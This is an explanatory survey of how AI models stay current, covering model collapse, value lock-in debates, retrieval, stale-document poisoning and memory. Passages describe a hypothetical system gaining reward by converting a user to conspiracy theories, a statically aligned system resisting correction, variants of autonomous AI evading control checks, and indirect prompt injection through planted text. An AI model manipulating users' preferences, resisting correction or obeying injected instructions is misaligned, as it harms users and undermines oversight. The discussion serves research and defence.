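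Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns perfectly from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease, in which case neither the next model nor any later one will mention it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues for long enough, only one of the original possibilities will remain. Real models also add errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

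To test the effect, they trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a dataset of the same size to train the next model, and they repeated the process for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, where lower is better. When later generations saw none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

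Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such studies had replaced old data with new, whereas developers usually add new data to the old. They trained series of small language models on a collection of children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the error on the original kind of story rose with every round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so they ran a third version with entirely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. The error still rose, though more slowly than when data was replaced.

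They also derived exact results for linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied instead by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

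This counters the claim that collapse is inevitable, but accumulating data does not always prevent damage. In a test with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even though the original pictures stayed in the data, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. In the language test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the "real" stories, and the largest model tested had only 125 million parameters.

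Accumulation does not keep a model up to date either. After 100 rounds, the original data make up only 1% of the pool, and they have not been updated. A developer who kept all human text from before 2024 and added only model output would have some protection against collapse, but the pool would contain no reliable information about an election in 2026.

### How much human data is enough

Answers vary widely, partly because researchers mean different things by "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that grows without limit, but note that others use it for a loss of variety or a build-up of artefacts from earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists after mixing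 real and synthetic data. These findings are compatible with the accumulation result if "collapse" includes a lasting loss that stops growing, such as an error 1.64 times the original.

Specific percentages need similar care. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, but it bases this on a mathematical bound, not on tests of large language models. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the output of diffusion models, which many image generators use, stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data was fresh. A much smaller share might also have been enough in that experiment.

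Hardt gives a precise condition under which language models trained partly on earlier models' output approach the distribution of human text. Suppose a share s of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model. If the new model reproduces this mixture exactly, its distance from the distribution of human text is multiplied by 1 − s each round. Any fixed share above zero therefore brings the distance toward zero. With 5% human text, the distance halves in about 14 rounds. The share can also decline over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on don't, because their sum is finite.

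Keeping all earlier model output in the pool makes the correction much slower. If human text makes up 10% of the data added each round, halving the distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

Hardt's calculation for language models assumes unlimited data, so rare material never disappears by chance. With no human text, a model in this theory would stay exactly as it was, whereas Shumailov and colleagues' models got worse. A very small share of human text could therefore satisfy Hardt's condition and still be too small in practice. The results support keeping the original human data and regularly adding new human data, but they don't establish a minimum share for a large commercial model.

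Other methods can reduce the need for human text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a training method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be machine-written. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists other remedies, such as training on synthetic answers when there is a way to check which are correct. For example, running a program to see whether it works adds information that the model's own output lacks. But *SynthSentry* points out that these remedies assume developers control the training loop, know which model wrote the data, or have labels for it. Developers who collect text from the web often have none of these advantages.

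Even text that people write themselves can carry a model's influence, because they may have learned from AI. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers’ Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best way to behave had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People could investigate for themselves, which carried a penalty and worked about 63% of the time, or copy an AI without penalty. The AI's knowledge always matched the population's average from the step before. In the long run, about 58% of people knew the best behaviour, the same as without the AI. Copying avoided the penalty but left fewer people to discover what had changed. The simulated AI learned only from people, so the result may not apply to a system that also takes its own measurements.

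## Fixed goals in a changing society

A system can have up-to-date facts and an outdated goal. A thermostat, for example, can measure the current temperature correctly while still being set for last year's tenant. AI developers face a harder version of this problem because they train models to act on people's wishes and values, which change over years and generations. Some writers argue that no system could keep a fixed goal in a changing society, while others argue that a powerful one could keep its goal for millions of years.

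### Static and dynamic alignment

In AI research, "alignment" roughly means getting a system to do what people want, which could mean what they wanted during training or what they want now. Suppose a man asks a bakery to send his daughter "the cake she wants" on every birthday. If the baker writes down "chocolate", her current favourite, the daughter will still get chocolate when she is thirty. If the baker phones her each year to ask, she will get whatever she wants by then. A statically aligned AI system pursues the specific things people wanted during training, while a dynamically aligned one follows the rule "do what people now want".

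A dynamic system does not need to update its parameters. In the notation y = f(x; θ), a static system stores the wishes in θ, whereas a dynamic one stores the rule in θ and reads the wishes from the input x. A thermostat with a dial is dynamic in this sense, and so, within limits, is a frozen language model that follows its user's instructions. Updating the parameters also does not make a system dynamic. A campaign tool that retrains every night to win more votes for the policies of 2020 is not dynamic, because its aim stays fixed.

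Even a dynamic system has a fixed rule that determines who counts as "people", how to find out what they want, and which wish prevails when someone wants both to save money and to book a holiday. If that rule excludes children's wishes and society later decides to give them more weight, the system will still exclude them.

Static and dynamic systems behave identically until people's wishes change, so a tester can distinguish them only by changing those wishes or convincing the system that they have changed. A static system is probably easier to train because it has one target, while a dynamic one must also recognise new wishes and detect lies about them. But a static system may accept correction only while its developers' wishes match its fixed goals, and resist once they differ. Developers may still prefer some rules to be static, such as a refusal to help make nerve gas, so that no user's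 present wish can override them.

### The argument that values cannot stay stable

In 2023, the writer Wolf Tivy argued in the magazine Palladium that no AI system could rule the world and keep its values. He was attacking the idea of a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agent that controls the whole future. His main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Any value system is a simplified model of reality, learned from the world as it was.
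2. A successful value system changes the world.
3. Its concepts then no longer fit the world.
4. When that happens, it has to give up its old commitments and adapt.
5. So no successful value system stays stable.

Tivy gives the example of liberty in America, which he thinks was a clear concept in the 18th century but has since become ambiguous, futile or even harmful because of its success. People cope by adopting new values, and the ones that work survive. An AI system could not do the same if its whole purpose was to protect a particular set of values.

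The first three premises are plausible for abstract values such as liberty, but the fourth is doubtful. A concept that fits the world badly creates hard cases, but an agent can settle those arbitrarily or ignore them. Judges have reinterpreted the US Bill of Rights many times since 1791, although its words have not changed. This partly supports Tivy, because it shows that a fixed text does not fix a value. But the interpretations changed partly because new judges replaced old ones, and an AI system need not have successors.

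The fourth premise also needs something that punishes an agent for not adapting, such as a rival. Tivy expects rivals to come from inside the agent. A large agent needs specialised parts, as a state needs an army and a treasury, and it has to try competing strategies that use the same space and resources. He argues that without an outside enemy these parts come into conflict even if they agree on ultimate values, and that war destroys any value that doesn't help win it.

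Tivy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. He takes them as a sign that stable rational agency may be mathematically impossible. However, an agent can keep a goal without being able to prove that it will.

### The argument from selection

Remmelt, a writer on the limits of AI control, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*. The essay is about "fully autonomous AI", an artificial system that keeps learning and can maintain itself without people. Its "code" includes software and also every stable arrangement in the hardware that affects what the system does. The argument runs as follows:

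1. Hardware wears out, so the system must keep making replacement parts in a messy and unpredictable world.
2. To stay adapted to that world, its code must keep changing.
3. These changes produce many variants, spread over many machines.
4. Some variants are better than others at getting themselves preserved or copied, so they become more common.
5. A control system can detect and correct only some of the effects that help variants spread.
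6. So the system drifts away from any goal its makers gave it, towards whatever keeps its hardware going.

Remmelt adds that machines and human bodies need very different conditions (melting silicon takes about 1,400 °C), and expects the drift to kill everyone within a few hundred years at most. The essay supports this timing by extending a thousand-year trend in energy use, on which waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But that result is better evidence that energy use will stop growing than that the timing is right.

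The second premise is true by definition, because a footnote in the essay excludes systems that stop learning from "fully autonomous AI". The argument therefore doesn't apply to today's frozen models, which people maintain. For systems that keep learning, the argument depends on whether selection acts faster than correction.

Suppose a variant gets copied 3% more often per round than the normal code, and a checking program deletes a share c of its copies each round. Every round then multiplies the ratio of variant to normal code by

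1.03 × (1 − c)

If the program catches 10% of the copies, the multiplier is about 0.93 and the variant dies out. If it catches none, the variant grows from one copy in a million to half of all copies in about 470 rounds. Remmelt argues that selection favours the variants that the checks miss, which is a serious problem for any fixed method of checking.

Operators can remove a variant without detecting it by restoring every machine from an archived original. If they do this every 100 rounds, the variant can grow only about nineteenfold before it disappears. But resets also erase whatever the system has learned since the last one, and they don't undo variations in the hardware, which Remmelt counts as code too.

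### How a goal could stay fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It assumes AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person. It claims only that such "lock-in" is feasible, not that it is likely.

The method starts with storage. Digital records can exist in several copies, and the majority can correct any copy that differs. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a local disaster from destroying them all.

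An institution could also store much more than a text. The Bible does not contain enough for anyone to know what its writers would have thought about the dilemmas new technologies create. Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving a whole AI mind that has learned the founders' values in detail, so that the institution can ask it about new cases.

Error correction does not prevent drift through learning, because a system that changes its mind after reading something new has processed the data correctly. Human values seem to be bound up with everything else a person knows, and the same may be true of AI. The proposed safeguards are:

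- starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each difficult decision, and telling it only what it needs to know;
- giving many copies the same facts in different orders and comparing their verdicts;
- having less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones, and resetting them often.

If some idea reliably changed the copies' minds, the institution could keep them away from it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change.

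Such an institution would also have to prevent rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power, and calculate that it could afford to have an AI system watch every person. When they wrote, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour to rent, and they expected the price to fall.

They are less confident about preventing drift than about storage or military control, and admit that they cannot rule out every source of it. They also assume that somebody has already learned how to give an AI system the intended values. The safeguards are further weakened because copies of the same mind share blind spots. Comparing the copies' verdicts exposes errors that only some of them make, but not errors they all make.

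### Whether a dominant system must adapt

Tivy and Remmelt both assume that a system must keep adapting or lose out to something that does. Finnveden and colleagues reply that this pressure comes from rivals, and that a dominant institution has none strong enough to matter. Tivy and Remmelt expect rivals to arise inside the system, as factions or as variants of its code. They therefore disagree about whether a dominant system can survive without its aims changing, either through its own learning or through competition between its parts.

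No government has kept its values unchanged for even a thousand years, which seems to support Tivy. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that past governments changed for reasons that might not affect an AI institution. Leaders died, foreign powers invaded, and soldiers sided with rebels. AI systems need not age, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and an automated army might never change sides.

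To show that lasting values are impossible, Tivy and Remmelt would have to rule out every possible design, including a stagnant society run by freshly reset copies of one mind, and neither does. A single working design would show that they are possible, but nobody has built or tested one. Lock-in is therefore a real possibility, but nobody knows how likely it is.

If lock-in is possible, an outdated goal is dangerous because people could not correct it. If the most powerful states of 1700 had locked in their values, they would have locked in slavery. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except those it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its goals could change, but its protections against other influences would stay fixed. This works only if people form their views independently of the system that is supposed to follow them.

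### Systems that gain by changing what people want

A system rewarded for satisfying people's current preferences can get that reward by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which the reward for an action depends on a person's state of mind, which the action can change.

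In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the theories at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. The total is 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead, even if it has no hostile intent.

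One remedy is to score everything by Bob's original preferences, which is a form of static alignment. This protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he already believes the theories, the system will keep him believing them and win him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later may not help, because by then he may want what the system has taught him to want.

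They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It can gain by changing them |
| The person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's initial preferences | Early views may become locked in |
| The preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on these |
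| Preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Preferences about the next step only | Quick manipulation can still pay |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the person might come to have, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

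No planning length removes every incentive to influence people. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, since the first exposure lowers the reward by 100 and brings no immediate gain. But it would encourage clickbait, which gains a click but later loses the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

Some influence is also welcome. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones, and few people would call her teacher manipulative. Carroll and colleagues accept that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Such a formula cannot distinguish teaching from manipulation, so somebody has to judge what the system is doing to people. Because the example is invented, it shows how an incentive can arise but not how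 often real systems act on it. The incentive is most direct in systems that update themselves on users' approval.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

Even a system with no incentive to change people's minds can make their beliefs a less reliable guide. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines what happens when a model learns its views from people who in turn learn from the model. Its hypothetical group consists of N − 1 people and one AI, all estimating an unknown quantity. The people take their own noisy measurements and tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, which they treat as independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they told it.

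Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, this happens when both weights are above 0.1, because each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If both weights are 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If both are 0.12, the multiplier is 1.44, and the recycled confidence soon outweighs the new measurements. The group then grows ever more confident in an answer that depends mostly on its early errors.

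Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each individual opinion less as a group grows, so having millions of users may not make the threshold easy to cross. The theorem does not account for people checking facts elsewhere or for models learning from sources other than their users.

They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions back to them. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions started out divided and ended up close together near one extreme. However, the simulated people received no outside evidence that could have corrected them.

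Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after such switches, but only two were statistically significant.

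Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The measure is also indirect, because people may raise fewer ideas with a chatbot without changing what they believe. A randomised trial would be more convincing, and they suggest that AI companies are well placed to run one.

### How developers revise a model's aims

In practice, developers neither fix a model's aims permanently nor let them follow every change in public opinion. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. People at the company revise it from time to time.

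OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call the Model Spec a "living document" and list what changed on 18 August 2026. The revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. It added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Such a document can therefore go out of date when models change, even if society does not. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another revision, dated 29 October 2026, which again clarified parts of the guidance.

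A revision reaches a frozen model only through retraining or its input. Between revisions, the model's general principles stay the same, but it can still respond differently to each user's instructions.

Having people write the revisions weakens the incentive in Bob's example, because a shift in users' opinions does not automatically change the model's aims. It also lets a single company decide which changes in society the revisions should reflect. For an earlier revision, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and commented on proposed rules. Some of their comments led to changes, though the company acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Consultation also leaves in place the slower loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, because the people who write and review the rules may have formed some of their views in conversation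 with earlier models.

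## Giving a fixed model current information

Retrieval gives a frozen model much of the current information it lacks, but the model still has to search at the right time and correctly use what it finds.

### From documents to an answer

For forty years, American courts had to accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear law if that reading was reasonable, under a rule called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, so it learned only the old rule.

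Suppose a law library wants Llama 3.1 to answer from the library's own collection. Software first splits every document into passages of a few hundred words, because a judgment can run to more than a hundred pages and only a few paragraphs will be relevant to any one question. Careless splitting can cause errors by separating an old rule from the sentence that overrules it, which makes the old rule look like current law.

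The software then indexes the passages. A keyword index lists the passages in which each word occurs. An embedding index uses a second model to turn every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar subjects get similar lists. Adding the new judgment to either index takes minutes.

When the question arrives, the software searches with the user's own words or has the language model rewrite them, perhaps as "judicial deference to agency interpretation". It then scores the passages. Keyword scoring favours rare words, for instance by giving a word that occurs in n of N passages the weight

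ln(N/n)

In a collection of a million passages, "court" might occur in 200,000 and "Chevron" in 500, which gives them weights of 1.6 and 7.6. BM25, a standard keyword method, uses a similar weight and also corrects for long passages and repeated words. Embedding search compares the question's list of numbers, q, with a passage's list, d, by the cosine of the angle between them:

q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This method can find a passage about "deference" when a user types "accept".

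Neither score measures whether a passage is still true. A 2010 textbook may match the question as well as the new judgment does, and forty years of legal writing contain many such textbooks. Some systems therefore re-rank the results by date, or by signs that a later document replaces an earlier one.

Finally, the software puts the best few passages into the input with their sources and dates, followed by the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. If the passages include the judgment, Llama 3.1 can answer that courts no longer have to defer, and cite the case. The citation lets the user check the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model interpreted the passage correctly.

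### Live search, tools and memory

In live web search, a search engine replaces the library's index, and the model usually decides when to use it. *Look It Up* (2025) points out that built-in search leaves both that decision and the wording of the query to the model. Developers guide the decision with written instructions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a set of these instructions from GPT-4.1 mini, which tell the model to search on changing information such as prices, costly decisions such as travel, and obscure facts.

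An agent can search several times, using each result to write the next query. But *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) found that agents often relied on the short extracts on the results page instead of opening the sources. Their accuracy swung from day to day, depending on whether the search engine showed the answer directly.

Search is one kind of tool call. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, a separate program carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input. Querying a stock exchange's database is a better way to find a current share price than searching the web, because the price may change before anyone writes a page about it.

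Persistent memory applies the same process to notes the system wrote itself. These notes can supply facts that no public document contains, such as a user's dietary needs, but they may be unchecked.

### How much retrieval repairs

For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. With search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%. The models scored above zero without search partly because a model can sometimes guess from the options.

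Search-augmented models make more errors on harder questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
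| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Most users would see higher figures than these, because 64 of the questions come from a set that experts refined until leading models consistently failed. On the easiest of the three sets, GPT-5.4 reached 85.7% with search. Gemma's small gain shows that a search engine is of little use to a model that handles the results badly. Some of the reference answers were also out of date, which accounted for 76% of the mistakes that Hu and colleagues found in them.

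To locate the failures, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence, then asked the model again with only that evidence. If the model then succeeded, but failed again when the other pages were added back, those pages had distracted it. For the two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most failures came after retrieval, mainly because of distraction, so a better search engine alone would not have fixed them.

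### When a model fails to search

The Chevron question contains no word such as "latest", and nothing in a model's training data up to 2023 shows that the rule has since changed. The model may therefore confidently give the old answer without using its search tool.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan measured how often models search when answering questions about news and about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were close to ideal, searching on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions. It got 38 of those right, so its search tool worked. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information", although it could have looked the answer up.

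Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The test software sent Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but by mistake never sent it to GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 Fast searched despite the instruction.

The wording of the question also mattered. About 58% of the news questions contained a time clue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan used a score, with a maximum of 1, that rises when a model searches and answers correctly and falls when it fails to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a clue, but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. A user who suspects that a fact has changed can therefore help by adding "as of today" to the question, but users who don't suspect a change are most at risk of getting an outdated answer.

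### When the input conflicts with the parameters

Once the new judgment is in the input, the model has two possible answers, one from the passage and one from training. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes complying with the passage from resolving the conflict, which requires detecting the disagreement and weighing the two answers. A model that only complies will be right whenever the passage is right.

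How often models follow a passage that contradicts their training depends on the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In one, researchers replaced a name in a passage with a different name, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In the other, models received a fluent passage supporting a different answer from their own, and followed it 96% of the time.

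The effect of a passage on a model's answer also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least likely to change the answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. This is unfortunate because changing facts are the main reason for using retrieval.

A model can fail to use a new fact when its input also contains the old version. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. For example, an early statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one named Thomas Kyd. When the input held the newest statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. Its score fell to 33 when the old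 statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65, and both models repeated the old fact in every new error.

Many of the old statements were true and the new ones were invented, so the models' training also favoured the old answer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the old statement from the effect of training. Real updates often involve both, because people wrote about the old fact for years before the model's training ended.

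### Old and false sources

A model that would otherwise answer correctly can get the answer wrong after reading an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, including the end of Chevron deference. They took only the questions each model answered correctly without retrieval, then showed it a passage based on a genuine but outdated source. The passages overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The models followed up-to-date passages in 97% to 100% of trials, so they readily used the documents without checking whether they still applied.

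Adding dates does little on its own. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old passage twice, once with a question date when it was still valid and once with a later date. Changing only the date altered few answers. When the input also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A label such as "overruled in June 2024" therefore helps more than a publication date, but somebody has to write it. Re-ranking by relevance, date and signs of replacement takes less labour, but it cut the share of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and only where the dates were reliable.

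Preferring the newest page is not a safe rule either. Hu and colleagues use the question of who has won the most Album of the Year awards. Until February 2024, two sound engineers shared the record with four wins each. A newer page from 2026 names Taylor Swift as the performer with the most wins, which is true but answers a different question. To measure such effects, they gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of documents that always included the correct evidence:

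| Other documents in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same kinds, plus false pages and old pages with new dates | 43.1% |
| The same documents, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The models judged documents largely by their website names. Swapping these names between correct and false documents cut accuracy by 23.6 points. The false pages had obviously suspicious addresses, so a careful forger would probably deceive the models more often. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to assess each document before answering raised its score from 43.1% to 57.6%, but the same method lowered the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

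### Consequences that no passage states

The new judgment also affects questions that do not mention Chevron. If someone asks whether an agency's new pollution rule will survive in court, a search may return only articles about pollution. Some may have been written on the assumption that judges will defer to the agency, and none is marked as outdated.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem in persistent memory. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The messages don't contradict each other, but an assistant should no longer suggest cycling when the user asks for help planning the week's commute. The paper presents 400 such cases and tests each with a question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that wrongly assumes it does, and an ordinary request that depends on the new situation. The best model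 answered 55.2% correctly. Systems often retrieved the new message but failed to act on it.

Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. A sensible person might ask first. The broken leg is a fairer test. A system could handle it better by checking which older notes a new note affects when it writes the new one, as a prototype by Chao and colleagues does. Training the fact into the model's parameters may not solve the problem, because models often fail to combine facts learned by fine-tuning with other facts, according to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026).

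### Learning from feedback with fixed weights

Memory can also hold lessons about how to do a job. Tablan and Taylor's agents store short written rules after each episode. They attempted 97 banking tasks four times each, and every task was a conversation with a simulated customer. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, so any gain from memory came on top of ordinary retrieval. After each attempt, some agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions if they had failed.

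| Average success rate | Policy search only | Memory with verdicts | Memory with corrections | Reading the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory. It did better with Claude's notes than with its own, because Claude had solved far more of the tasks.

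The gains came from repeating the same tasks. When an agent first attempted one of the later tasks, its memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts succeeded about as often as they did without memory. The rules helped with cases the agent had met before, but there is little sign that they made it better at banking in general. Tablan and Taylor suggest that the tasks were too independent for lessons to carry over. A test with more closely related tasks could check this.

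Memory with corrections was also less dependable than memory with verdicts. After succeeding at a task, Mistral Large succeeded again on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections and 88% with verdicts. It never solved 65 of the 97 tasks, even with corrections. The feedback was always accurate, but real customers may complain about a correct decision or miss a wrong one.

### When notes are enough and when training is needed

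*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares storing text with training weights. It divides change into new kinds of task, facts that change at a definite moment, gradual drift, and changes caused by an agent's own actions. It tests eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. One rewrites the system prompt and another maintains a "playbook" of advice, both without changing the weights. Four train the weights, and two compress information into small additional components or temporary changes.

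| Kind of change | Test | Prompts and playbooks | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of task | Using tools, then finance, then biology | Fast gains, mostly lost at the next stage | One method ended at or above its starting score on all three |
| Changed facts | Monthly copies of Wikipedia | Largest gains on changed facts, losses on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning gained without such losses |
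| Gradual drift | Predicting share prices from annual reports | Got worse on later years | Two methods improved on later years, while reinforcement learning got worse |
| The agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | Improved | Improved |

The method that did best on new tasks trains the model on new examples while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version. Keeping the answers close preserved old skills but made changed facts harder to learn. In the email test, a playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and weight training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40%. The two models had different starting success rates, so these gains do not show which method is better.

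The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient for most kinds of change. That is reasonable for new skills but weaker for changed facts, because none of the eight methods used the obvious remedy of retrieving the current Wikipedia page when the question arrived. The losses on unchanged facts also largely disappeared when the researchers removed cosmetic edits from the Wikipedia data and gave credit for partly correct answers. The best result on share prices, about 62% on later years, is uncertain too, because each year had only 50 test reports and random guessing would do that well on 50 reports about 6% of the time.

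The prompt-rewriting method keeps all its lessons in a single text, so advice on biology can displace advice on finance. A store with separate entries, like Tablan and Taylor's, should avoid this kind of forgetting. The two studies' results are consistent if stored text is enough when the system can recognise a situation and someone can write down what to do, while skills that are hard to put into words require training.

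### Planted text and the ability to undo

Anyone who can publish a web page, send an email or edit a shared file may be able to put text into a model's input. That text may contain false claims or instructions. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text, so it can follow instructions in a page as if they came from the developer or user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is most dangerous when the model can also act, for example by sending messages or moving money.

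Persistent memory can prolong the damage, because a planted claim saved in the notes may return in later conversations. Tablan and Taylor's system accepts new notes only after a task ends and filters out malicious ones. Developers can also limit which sources a system reads and require a person's approval for important actions. A closed collection carries less risk than the open web, but it may lack the newest facts.

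Stored text is easier to remove than information in a model's weights. If a law library finds a forged judgment in the collection its AI system searches, the library can delete the judgment's passages from the index, along with any copies and any notes the system wrote after reading the forgery.

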